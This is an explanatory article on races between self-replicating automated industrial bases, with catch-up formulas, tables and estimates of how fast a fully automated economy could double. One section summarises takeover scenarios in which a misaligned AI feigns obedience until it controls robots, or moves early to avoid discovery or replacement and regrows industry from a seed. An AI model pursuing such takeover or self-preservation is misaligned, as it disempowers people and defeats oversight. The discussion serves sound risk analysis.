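# Doubling-time races between self-replicating automated industrial bases

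## What is a doubling-time race between automated industrial bases?

A doubling-time race is a contest between two sides in which the challenger starts with a smaller industrial base than the incumbent but doubles it faster, and so would overtake the incumbent given enough time. An industrial base here is the stock of machines, factories, power plants, mines and robots that a side controls and can use to build more of the same or to build weapons. The incumbent can attack while it is still ahead, so the challenger must either overtake it before an attack or survive one with enough left to keep growing.

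No such race has happened yet, because every industrial base still depends on human workers. The subject comes from a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and what would happen to physical production if it also operated robots. Most writers use "AGI" to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

### Why human labour limits growth

In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). A shortage of workers, rather than machines, limits that pace, because a firm can order a second factory but not the second workforce needed to run it. Binder builds his account of growth on this constraint in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Extra factories would stand idle today for lack of staff, so the United States consumes about four-fifths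 of what it produces, and most of what it reinvests replaces worn-out equipment.

If machines supply the labour instead, a factory's output can include the workers for the next factory, and it becomes worth reinvesting far more of what the economy makes. Davidson describes a loop in which output becomes labour, which then produces more output. Binder adds that the loop needs no new science. Standard theory ties growth in the richest countries to new ideas, but it assumes that nobody can manufacture a workforce.

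All this assumes that machines can do every job that matters, or nearly every one. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who model automation, treat all tasks as essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total production finite. On that view, a single task that only people can do could limit all production. Binder replies that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers. This assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining jobs.

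### Doubling time, growth rate and self-replication

The doubling time, *d*, is the time an industrial base takes to double in size. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, described it roughly as the time a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce another set of the same size. He distinguishes this from the financial return on a machine. A robot might earn back its purchase price within weeks or months, but the industrial base doubles only when the steelworks and power stations behind the robot have doubled too.

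The growth rate, *g*, expresses the same fact as a continuous rate of increase per year. If a base of starting size K₀ grows steadily, its size after *t* years is

K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt)

and it has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so

*g* = 0.693 / *d*

with *d* in years. A base that doubles in one year therefore has a growth rate of 0.693 a year. (It grows by 100% over that year, and not by 69.3%, because the machines it builds in the spring are already helping to build the machines of the autumn.) The 30-year doubling of recent history works out at about 0.023 a year. Published estimates for a fully automated base mostly run from some months to a couple of years.

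Two industrial bases with the same doubling time keep the same size ratio. In Davidson's example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, and it stays eight times as large if both grow at the same steady rate, whether that rate is today's or thirty times today's. The ratio changes only if the doubling times differ or one side starts its fast growth earlier. In Binder's example of a head start, output doubles every year, so a side that starts two years earlier produces four times as much.

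A self-replicating industry is a set of machines that together can make every machine in the set. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that this would more plausibly be a whole array of factories, some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. Individual robots probably will not be able to copy themselves, so only the array as a whole would self-replicate. Most of the machines would not need to look human. Humanoid robots suit the early stages because existing equipment was designed for people, but later equipment would not have to be.

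### Where the question came from

The mathematician John von Neumann supplied two pieces of the theory. In the late 1940s he worked out the logic of a machine that can reproduce. It needs a constructor that follows a coded description and a way to copy that description, so that the offspring gets both the body and the instructions for building another. This showed that self-reproduction involves no paradox, but not where the parts would come from. His earlier work on expanding economies, published in 1937, bears more directly on the speed of growth. An economy that reinvests all its output has a maximum steady growth rate for given methods of production, which writers on automation now call the Von Neumann growth rate.

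In his 2023 interview, Shulman combined the idea of machines that build machines with the prospect of AGI. He begins with an economy in which AI does the thinking and people are valuable mainly for manual work, with an AI coaching each worker through a smartphone and headset. If the car industry switched to making robots and produced the same mass of machinery as it does now, it could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. At ten times that scale, the few billion human workers would matter little to physical production, and the automated base would keep producing factories and robots by itself. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, adds that a country that delays could face rivals whose economies grow to 10, then 100, then 1,000 times the size of its own.

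Davidson and Rose Hadshar named the process the "industrial explosion" in their May 2025 Forethought essay. They divide it into three stages: human labour directed by AI, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, in which very small machines build nearly anything. They rightly call the essay a rough research note, since its estimates rest on simple comparisons of what machines cost with what they produce. Binder has since studied the question more rigorously using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. His *The AI industrial explosion part 1* contrasts these expectations with those of most economists, who predict that AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder explains the gap by arguing that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. He grants that it may not.

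### Three versions of the contest

In the simplest version, one country automates its industry and another does not, or does so later or more slowly. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of a 2023 interview, Shulman argues that a major power left out of the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. A country could compete without having the best AI. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses the possibility that authoritarian states lose the race to AGI but still win the race for industrial dominance. A side could also be a group of countries, since no country today makes everything that modern industry requires. Davidson thinks a trading bloc, such as the United States and its allies, is more likely than a single country to outgrow everyone else.

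Davidson's essay on states deliberately leaves out military intervention, an omission that matters a great deal for a small challenger. On the web forum LessWrong, where the essay is discussed under the title *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that even a small nation could outgrow all the others if it had a large enough head start in AI, probably years and perhaps only months. His argument assumes that the others neither attack it nor impose a very strong blockade. Without that assumption, the problem becomes a doubling-time race.

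In the second version, the challenger is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the incumbents are human states. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, is an early statement of the wider worry that such systems could disempower humanity. Industry can play two different roles in a takeover. In one of Shulman's scenarios, the AI systems wait while people go on building robots and military hardware, unaware that hostile AIs already control the software. One day the machines stop obeying orders, and the AI gains the larger industrial base without a race.

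A race begins if the AI moves early, while it controls little. Shulman says it might do so because people could discover it if it waited, or a newer generation of AI could replace it. It would then need a starting industrial base. A government that had fallen behind its rivals might provide factories and workers in exchange for technology. At the extreme, a few remote facilities might hold enough toolmaking equipment to serve as a seed from which the AI could regrow an industry. Shulman calls this a very extreme technological demand. With present technology the seed would have to be very large, and a compact one would require technology that the AI had yet to develop. He also sees a difference in what deters the two sides. A misaligned AI might accept the loss of many of its copies if some survived with the means to rebuild, whereas human governments cannot treat their populations that way.

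The third version, in which a later AI competes with one that is already entrenched, has received much less attention. The closest treatment is another passage in the LessWrong discussion, though it concerns factions that control superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) rather than AIs acting on their own. The commenter supposes that the first faction to get such AI expects a rival to match it within six months. That faction would look for a way to slow the rival down in the meantime, through weapons or political manoeuvre, and would probably find one. Davidson raises the possibility that a latecomer could catch up if progress in AI software levels off while the build-up of industry still has many years to run, because the latecomer could then obtain AI about as good as the leader's. But equally good AI does not make the latecomer's industrial base double faster than the leader's.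 An entrenched AI has already removed the limit of human labour, so the challenger would need some other source of speed, such as better machine designs or a willingness to reinvest more.

### The four quantities that decide it

The same quantities determine the outcome whoever the parties are. One is the starting size ratio, which is how many times larger the incumbent's base is than the challenger's when the race begins. A state that automates before its neighbour may face a ratio of two or ten, while an AI that starts from a handful of workshops faces an enormous one. The outcome also depends on how the two doubling times compare. A challenger that doubles every year gains quickly on an incumbent that takes 30 years to double, but slowly on one that takes 14 months.

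The rate of destruction is the share of a base that enemy action removes in a given time, and it subtracts directly from the growth rate. A base growing at a continuous rate of 0.693 a year would double every year, but if it loses machines at the same rate, it stays the same size. In a real war the rate of destruction would not be constant, since a larger enemy can usually destroy more. The standard way to model this is with the Lanchester equations, in which each side's losses depend on the size and effectiveness of the other side's force.

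The last quantity is the time until the incumbent attacks. Engineering roughly determines the doubling times, but the incumbent decides whether and when to attack. It has to notice the build-up, believe that it will continue, and judge that striking now is better than being in a weaker position later. An attack made because the target is expected to grow stronger is called a preventive strike. If the incumbent never attacks, the size ratio and the doubling times determine the outcome, and the faster side eventually wins as long as it stays faster. An attack in the first month would leave the other side almost no time to benefit from a short doubling time.

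### Industrial size and military power

Models of the race use the size of an industrial base to approximate military power. Binder notes that war planners funded input-output tables to learn how fast industry could produce arms. He expects automation to strengthen the link between industry and arms, because an automated economy would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers. A state with few people could then field more firepower than a populous one. He measures industrial size by physical output rather than gross domestic product because prices would collapse for anything machines could make in bulk.

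The stand-in is still rough. Two bases of equal value can differ in what they can make, and a country full of machine tools could switch to making weapons more easily than one full of clothing factories and office towers. Richer sides have also lost wars. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised Vietnam and Afghanistan, Shulman answered that American technology in both wars could destroy any fixed position but could not suppress an insurgency under the legal and ethical limits the occupiers observed. But factories and power plants are themselves fixed positions, so a base may grow very fast and remain easy to hit.

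Nuclear weapons are the strongest challenge to the assumption that a larger economy brings dominance. In an exchange reproduced in the LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Before 1945, a state's capacity to resist coercion depended heavily on its economy. A state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can resist coercion even if its economy is much smaller. This capability could protect a challenger while it grows or an incumbent that has been outgrown. Davidson accepted that his essay should have addressed this. The reply offered in the discussion is that such a large economic lead would eventually produce technology able to eliminate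 the other side's second strike. That may be right, but it depends on whether the leading state could find and destroy hidden weapons, which can't be established by comparing industrial capacity.

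## How long would a smaller base that doubles faster need to catch up?

A challenger that starts at a tenth of the incumbent's size and doubles every year would catch up in about three and a half years if the incumbent doubled every 20 years, but would need about 23 years if the incumbent doubled every 14 months. These figures assume that neither side attacks and that doubling times stay fixed. Davidson and Hadshar's essay for Forethought gives some reason to treat them as fixed, since the stock of robots would grow at a constant rate if robot technology stayed the same and resources did not run short. This is a simplification, because growth might speed up as a base gets larger. The formulas and tables below are original calculations, and the works cited with them are used as inputs or checks.

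### The catch-up formula

Let L be the incumbent's starting size and d_L its doubling time in years, and let S and d_S be the same quantities for the challenger. After *t* years the challenger has doubled t/d_S times and the incumbent t/d_L times. The challenger draws level when

S × 2^(t/d_S) = L × 2^(t/d_L)

Dividing both sides by S and by 2^(t/d_L) leaves the size ratio, L/S, alone on the right. Taking logarithms to base 2 then gives the catch-up time:

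t = log₂(L/S) / (1/d_S − 1/d_L)

The top of the fraction is the number of doublings by which the challenger trails at the start. A base one-tenth as large as its rival is 3.32 doublings behind, because 2 to the power of 3.32 is about 10. The bottom is the number of doublings the challenger gains on the incumbent each year. If the challenger doubles every year and the incumbent every 20 years, the challenger gains 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 doublings a year and catches up in 3.32 / 0.95, or about 3.5 years.

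| Size ratio (L/S) | Challenger doubles in | Incumbent doubles in | Catch-up time | Challenger has grown | Incumbent has grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 20 years | 3.5 years | 11-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 6.6 years | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 10 | 1 year | 20 months | 8.3 years | 320-fold | 32-fold |
| 10 | 1 year | 14 months | 23 years | 10-million-fold | 1-million-fold |
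| 100 | 1 year | 20 years | 7.0 years | 130-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 100 | 6 months | 1 year | 6.6 years | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 20 years | 10.5 years | 1,400-fold | 1.4-fold |

Catch-up time is proportional to the logarithm of the initial size ratio. If the smaller base doubles every year and the larger one every 20 years, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 adds three and a half years, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds the same again. An AI that began with a millionth of the incumbent's industry would catch up in 21 years. The difference in growth rates has a much stronger effect, because halving it doubles the catch-up time.

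An error in the challenger's doubling time therefore matters more than a proportionally equal error in the size ratio. Suppose estimates put the leader at 10 times the challenger's size, with the leader doubling every 20 years and the challenger every year. The challenger would then catch up in 3.5 years. If the leader is actually 20 times larger, catching up takes 4.5 years, but if the challenger actually doubles every two years, it takes 7.4 years.

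The 20-month row compares two automated economies that differ only in how much of their output they reinvest. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double in about a year if it reinvested everything and in about 20 months if it reinvested half. Another of his examples, in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, can be used to check the formula. Two countries start at equal size. One saves all its output and grows at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year, while the other saves half and grows at about 0.40. The first gains 0.58 doublings a year on the second, so after two years it is 2.2 times as large, which agrees with Binder's rounded figure of twice the production.

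In a military contest, a challenger might be safe from attack at half the incumbent's size, or it might need to be twice the incumbent's size to prevail. Multiplying L in the formula by the required size ratio gives the time needed to reach that ratio. In the first row of the table, the challenger reaches half the incumbent's size after 2.4 years and twice its size after 4.5.

Davidson considers an extreme case for Forethought in which a single AI company tries to outgrow the rest of the world. The company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion everywhere else, and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion. By the formula, it catches up in 8.7 months if everyone else's capital doubles every 20 years. If the company's capital instead doubles every year, as Davidson estimates it would just after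 AGI, catching up takes about nine years. He said he would bet against monthly doubling that early. He later added that AI might already be well beyond human level when the build-up began, which he thought made the scenario more plausible.

Economic history offers a loose parallel. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that a sum of four exponential curves fits two million years of world output well. Each new way of producing, such as farming or industry, grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. In such a sum, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates, however small it starts. When the rates differ a hundredfold, catching up takes only about 1% longer than if the older part were not growing. But a rival state could take up automation, just as hunters could take up farming.

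### When the incumbent copies the challenger

Suppose the incumbent keeps its old methods for a delay of D years and then adopts the challenger's, so that both sides double every d_S years from then on. (Whether it could do so is a separate matter.) The challenger gains ground only during the delay, and its total gain in doublings is

D × (1/d_S − 1/d_L)

After that the ratio between the two sides never changes.

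For example, a challenger might start at a tenth of the incumbent's size and double every year, while the incumbent doubles every 20 years. With a delay of two years, the challenger gains 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 doublings on the incumbent, which multiplies its relative size by 3.7. It then stays at about 37% of the incumbent's size, even if both sides go on to grow a thousandfold. The table gives the challenger's final relative size for other delays, with the same doubling times.

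| Delay before the incumbent copies | Challenger's final size, starting at 1/10 | Challenger's final size, starting at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19% of incumbent | 1.9% of incumbent |
| 2 years | 37% | 3.7% |
| 3 years | 72% | 7.2% |
| 4 years | 139% | 14% |
| 5 years | 269% | 27% |

The challenger overtakes only if the delay is longer than the catch-up time, which is 3.5 years in the first column of results and 7.0 in the second. A delay of a given length also helps a challenger more if it doubles faster. A challenger that doubled every six months would get 3.9 doublings from a two-year delay, so if it started at a tenth of the incumbent's size, it would end the delay about 50% larger than the incumbent.

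The fourfold lead that Binder expects from a two-year head start applies only to countries that start at the same size. With the same head start, a country that begins at a quarter of its rival's size would only catch up, and one that begins at a tenth would still be well behind. Such a head start could decide a race between the United States and China, but it would not on its own let a small state overtake either of them.

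Although the ratio between the two bases stays fixed, the absolute gap widens. When copying begins in the two-year example, the challenger has 4 units of industry and the incumbent 10.7, a difference of 6.7. Five years later they have 128 and 343, a difference of 215. Whether the wider gap makes the challenger less secure depends on how losses in a war scale with the size of the two forces.

The calculation also assumes that the incumbent reaches the faster doubling time as soon as it starts to copy. It probably would not, because an economy built to serve consumers has too few of the machines that make other machines. In Binder's model of an American build-out after AGI, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Suppose the incumbent's whole industrial base followed that schedule before it settled into yearly doubling. It would double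 twice in six years, while the challenger doubled six times. In the two-year example, the challenger would draw level about two years after copying began and end up six times the incumbent's size instead of 37% of it.

That result probably overstates the challenger's advantage. Electricity is one of the slower parts of the economy to expand, and the comparison assumes the challenger had the right mix of machines from the first day. A challenger that had to convert its own industry during the race would lose much of the advantage. Still, the conversion time can matter more than how long the incumbent takes to decide to copy.

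### Growth up to a ceiling

Exponential growth stops when a base runs out of land, energy or materials. The usual way to represent this is a logistic curve, on which growth slows as the base approaches a maximum size M:

dK/dt = g × K × (1 − K/M)

Here K is the size of the base and dK/dt is the speed at which it is growing. While K is a small fraction of M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling the growth rate has fallen to half of *g*, and at the ceiling it is zero. Starting from size K₀, the base after *t* years is

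K(t) = M / (1 + (M/K₀ − 1) × e^(−gt))

Suppose the challenger starts at size 1 and would double every year with unlimited room, but its territory can support a base no larger than 8. The incumbent starts at 10, doubles every 20 years and is far from any limit.

| Year | Challenger without a ceiling | Challenger with a ceiling of 8 | Incumbent | Limited challenger as a share of incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
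| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 27% |
| 4 | 16 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 48% |
| 7 | 128 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 | 14.1 | 56% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8.0 | 20 | 40% |

The limited challenger grows much faster than the incumbent for several years but never overtakes it. Its size relative to the incumbent peaks at about 60% in the seventh year, then falls as the incumbent continues its slow growth. A shorter doubling time would make the peak come sooner but would not lift the challenger above its ceiling of 8. With a ceiling of 100, the challenger would catch up after 3.7 years, barely later than with no ceiling.

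Solar power gives a rough idea of where a territorial ceiling might lie. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, a later instalment of Binder's series, puts average sunlight at a sunny site at about 200 watts per square metre, counting nights. A panel that converts a quarter of it and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring delivers 40 watts. A challenger with 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea, could therefore generate at most about 4 terawatts by covering all of it with panels. Humanity now uses about 18 terawatts. An incumbent using a quarter of that, or 4.5 terawatts, would stay ahead of the challenger on this measure without growing. The challenger could raise its ceiling with nuclear plants or imported fuel, although an enemy could cut off the imports.

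A small state could also expand beyond its borders. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gives the United Arab Emirates as an example of a country that might allow rapid construction while the United States held back, and might raise its income a hundredfold. He expects the construction to start at home and then spread to trading partners, the oceans and space. Land per person differs more than a thousandfold between Singapore and countries such as Australia, but he points out that most of Earth's natural resources lie outside any state's territory. Each step abroad would require either other countries' consent or the power to act without it, so borders limit a challenger more when the incumbent is trying to contain it.

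Some limits apply to the whole planet. 80,000 Hours identifies waste heat as the hardest of these to engineer around, because a large enough machine economy would produce heat faster than the Earth could radiate it away. Land is another limit, since covering all of it with the panels in Binder's design would yield about 6,000 terawatts. That is roughly 330 times present energy use, or a little over eight doublings.

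A shared limit on growth can keep a challenger from catching up even when it would do so under the catch-up formula. If both sides draw on the same pool of land and scarcity slows them in equal proportion, catching up takes longer than the first table shows but requires the same amount of growth. Suppose the incumbent starts at 4.5 terawatts and the challenger at a tenth of that. If the challenger's doubling time is one year and the incumbent's is two, they draw level at 45 terawatts each, which the land could easily supply. If the doubling times are 12 and 14 months, each side would have to reach 4.5 million terawatts. The land would run out long before that, with the challenger at about 32% of the incumbent's size. A challenger that doubles only slightly faster would therefore never overtake the incumbent on Earth, even if nobody attacked it.

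Shortages of materials would probably set a less rigid limit. The panel design in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts and of tin near 1,000, but seawater contains more iodine and other designs could avoid caesium. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. That would lower a growth rate of 0.788 a year by only about 0.02. Oil is scarcer, since building an economy four times as large by present methods would use up most of the reserves, but electricity could replace it with some loss of speed. A real base might therefore keep growing at close to full speed for longer than the logistic curve implies. This would help a challenger with plenty of land, but it would not change the outcome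 for one whose territory is too small.

Davidson notes in his essay for Forethought that a country far ahead in technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology allows and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. It could keep its lead by claiming new resources before they did. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have room for many more doublings than rivals confined to the planet. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of those resources or only about 60%.

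## How fast could industry double if machines did all the work?

Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double in about nine months to 1.2 years if it kept today's production methods and reinvested everything it made. Davidson and Hadshar estimated roughly one year using two much cruder methods. The assumptions behind these figures matter because catch-up times depend heavily on the doubling time.

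### What the tables record

An input-output table has a row and a column for each industry. The column for aircraft manufacturing shows how many dollars of aluminium, electricity and every other input go into each dollar of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables, which takes so long that the latest full set covers 2017.

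These purchases are only the materials that production uses up. An industry must also own equipment and buildings before it can produce anything, and its growth depends mostly on how much of these it needs. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (Binder, revised 9 May 2026) takes figures for these holdings from separate government tables of fixed assets. According to the same tables, equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year to wear, and structures lose 2 to 4%. Binder adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry relies on, which brings the total to about $34 trillion.

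The model divides the economy into 398 sectors, but the asset tables cover only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each sector the capital needs of the broader industry it belongs to. The 398 sectors therefore make the capital data look more precise than they are.

### A worked example with two industries

Suppose an economy has one industry that makes machines and another that produces energy. Neither industry employs people, and no one consumes their output. The numbers in this example are invented.

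| Needed for each unit of yearly output | Machine industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up as parts | 0.2 | 0 |
| Energy used up | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Machines the industry must own | 0.5 | 2 |

The economy starts with 100 machines, 50 in the machine industry and 50 in the energy industry. The machine industry can make 100 new machines a year, and the energy industry can produce 25 units of energy. Machine-making uses 20 of those units and the energy industry uses the other 5. Of the 100 new machines, 20 go into other machines as parts and 10 replace the tenth of the original machines that wear out each year. That leaves 70 to add to the original 100, a growth rate of 0.70 a year, so the economy doubles in 0.693 / 0.70, or almost exactly one year.

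This economy grows fastest when its machines are split equally between making machines and producing energy. With 30 machines making machines and 70 producing energy, nearly half the energy is wasted and the growth rate falls to 0.38. With 60 and 40, the machine industry has too little energy to run at capacity, and the rate is 0.54. Only the equal split uses all the machines and all the energy. Because both industries then expand in the same proportion, the economy can keep growing at 0.70 indefinitely.

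With 398 sectors nobody can find the best mix by trial and error, but the same balance can be written as one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. A holds the materials each industry uses up per unit of output, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it must own. Everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacement or expansion at the growth rate *g*. Rearranging gives

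(I − A − D)⁻¹ B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The matrix on the left takes a plan for new capacity and works out the total output each industry would have to deliver to build it, including the parts for the parts. For most lists x, the answer comes out in different proportions from the plan. A list that keeps its proportions, so that the matrix merely multiplies it by some number, is an eigenvector, and the number is its eigenvalue. In the example the matrix turns 100 units of machines and 25 of energy into about 143 and 36, which is the same mix 1.43 times larger. So 1/*g* is 1.43 years, and *g* is 0.70.

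A large matrix has many eigenvalues, but in an economy whose industries all depend on one another, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only the largest corresponds to a mix of outputs in which every industry produces a positive amount. The economy's growth rate, called the Von Neumann growth rate, is therefore one divided by that eigenvalue.

Von Neumann's original model is more general, because it lets several processes compete to make the same good. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out the model's two assumptions, that every process uses up some input and that the economy has a process for making every good it uses. The second is hard for a small challenger to meet, since it may be unable to make its own chips or bearings. Binder's calculation meets it by treating the United States as a closed economy.

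An economy that grows for long enough approaches its maximum growth rate, whatever mix of industries it starts with. Today's American economy has a mix poorly suited to fast growth, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift to a better one, which takes several years. At the maximum rate, construction would make up nearly 20% of output, up from about 5% today, and machinery would make up 17%, up from 1%.

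### What it costs to replace the workers

Binder finds that the economy could grow at 0.61 a year if labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours. He then adds the cost of the machines that do the work. In his central case, a humanoid robot body costs $30,000, which assumes that mass production would make robots about as cheap to build as cars. Each robot runs almost continuously and does the work of about four full-time employees, who would each cost $70,000 a year.

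Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires a share of a data centre to do the thinking. Binder prices a server with eight AI chips at about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. It performs about 30 petaflops, or 30 million billion calculations a second. He relies on a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that one petaflop is plausibly enough to match a human brain. Since a person works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, one server replaces about 130 people. Each worker therefore requires about $3,300 of computing equipment, plus $7,500 for a quarter-share of a robot if the work is manual. These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56.

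If robots were ten times as expensive and each worker needed ten times as much computing, the growth rate for plants staffed around the clock would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 18. Binder wrote in August 2026 that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with his own table. The challenger would take about 70% longer to catch up with an incumbent that barely grows. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing requirement spans a factor of 10,000, so if his central figure lies in the middle, the true requirement could be 100 times that figure. But the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, and Binder's calculation does not account for further declines.

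In the central case, operating hours affect growth more than robot prices do. In the two-industry example, doubling the running hours halves the machines needed per unit of output and raises the growth rate from 0.70 to 1.50. The rate more than doubles because machines are assumed to wear out with age, not use. Binder makes the same assumption. If wear rose in proportion to output, his growth rate would be about 0.025 lower with round-the-clock staffing and 0.09 lower at the theoretical maximum.

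The table gives Binder's annual growth rates as he adds each cost to the ones above it. The round-the-clock staffing column allows for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, while the last column assumes every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects an automated economy's growth rate to fall between the two.

| Included in the calculation | Present hours | Round-the-clock staffing | Every hour of the week |
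|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel needing twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all of these | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

All these rates assume full reinvestment, so an economy that also supplied consumers would grow more slowly.

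### Ore, fuel and electricity

Mining takes more equipment as ores get poorer, because halving the metal content means crushing twice as much rock for the same metal. Among the bulk metals, this matters most for copper. The average ore mined has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock means mining about as much again. Binder estimates that mines would then be working ores of 0.37% copper, with 1.4 times today's equipment per tonne of copper. With an economy ten times today's size, the ore would be 0.15% copper and mines would need 3.3 times today's equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times the energy. Manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium well before that. Aluminium motors are about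 1.3 times as large for the same output, which most industrial users could accept.

Ore depletion depends on the total amount of metal the world has used, not on how many times one side's industry has doubled. A challenger with 1% of world industry could double six times and still be smaller than world industry is today. Poorer ore would therefore slow a small challenger only late in the race, unless the incumbent was also growing fast and using up the same deposits.

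Energy is a bigger constraint. If oil and gas needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate with round-the-clock staffing would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Switching to electricity would lower it more. Binder gets 0.50 for an economy run entirely on nuclear power and 0.45 for one run on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, both at projected 2030 costs. At 2023 costs, the solar figure is 0.37. Each case relies on a single technology and omits extra transmission and backup. The two-industry example shows why energy matters so much. Half the machines there already produce energy, and if each unit of energy needed four machines instead of two, the growth rate would drop from 0.70 to 0.43.

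In his headline rates, Binder doubles the capital needs of mining and fuel to account for both poorer ore and the move to renewable power. This lowers the rate by only 0.09, while his separate solar calculation lowers it by 0.34. The 1.2-year and nine-month doubling times therefore fit an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels better than one that gives them up. Oil would run short early, but coal could supply many times today's economy, with catastrophic damage to the climate. A side that accepted that damage could grow faster than one that did not.

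### Why construction delays cost more when growth is fast

A factory under construction ties up materials that could have been used to produce something else. The loss is small in a slow economy. Binder estimates that a two-year delay loses about 10% of the capital cost when money earns 5% a year. The loss is much larger in an economy that doubles every ten months, because output would double more than twice in those two years.

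*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains the effect with a single industry whose capital K produces new capital at a rate *r* per year, but whose output takes τ years to come into use:

dK/dt = r × K(t − τ)

If K grows steadily at the rate *g*, the capital of τ years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

g = r × e^(−gτ)

The unknown *g* appears on both sides because the same delay slows growth more when growth is faster. For an *r* of 0.79 and a delay of six months, the growth rate is 0.59, close to the 0.58 in Binder's full model when equipment and buildings both take six months. Doubling the industry's productivity, to an *r* of 1.58, raises growth only to 0.97. Delays therefore reduce how much any improvement in machines or methods speeds up growth, and this effect gets stronger as the doubling time gets shorter.

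Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings in his headline rates. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If buildings had an average delay of two years and equipment had none, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, and industry would still double in 1.4 years.

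The one-industry formula also gives a rough growth rate for the solar economy with delays, which Binder's table of headline rates leaves out. A delay of about three and a half months reproduces the fall from 0.70 to 0.59 in his model. The same delay lowers the solar rate from 0.45 to about 0.40, for a doubling time of 1.7 years. This agrees with Binder's statement in his August article that an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one.

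### Other countries' tables

To see whether American data are unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries. He used 2018 tables with 45 sectors and the countries' present operating hours. Excluding Ireland and Britain, the average rate was 0.54 a year, or a doubling time of 1.3 years. Ireland's apparent rate of 1.14 comes from multinational companies that book profits there without keeping the matching equipment there. Britain's 0.92 probably reflects faulty data on its capital stock.

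| Country | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 years |
| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Greece | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 years |

The American rate is about a tenth lower here than in the detailed calculation. Binder attributes the gap to the coarser tables, which average fast and slow industries together.

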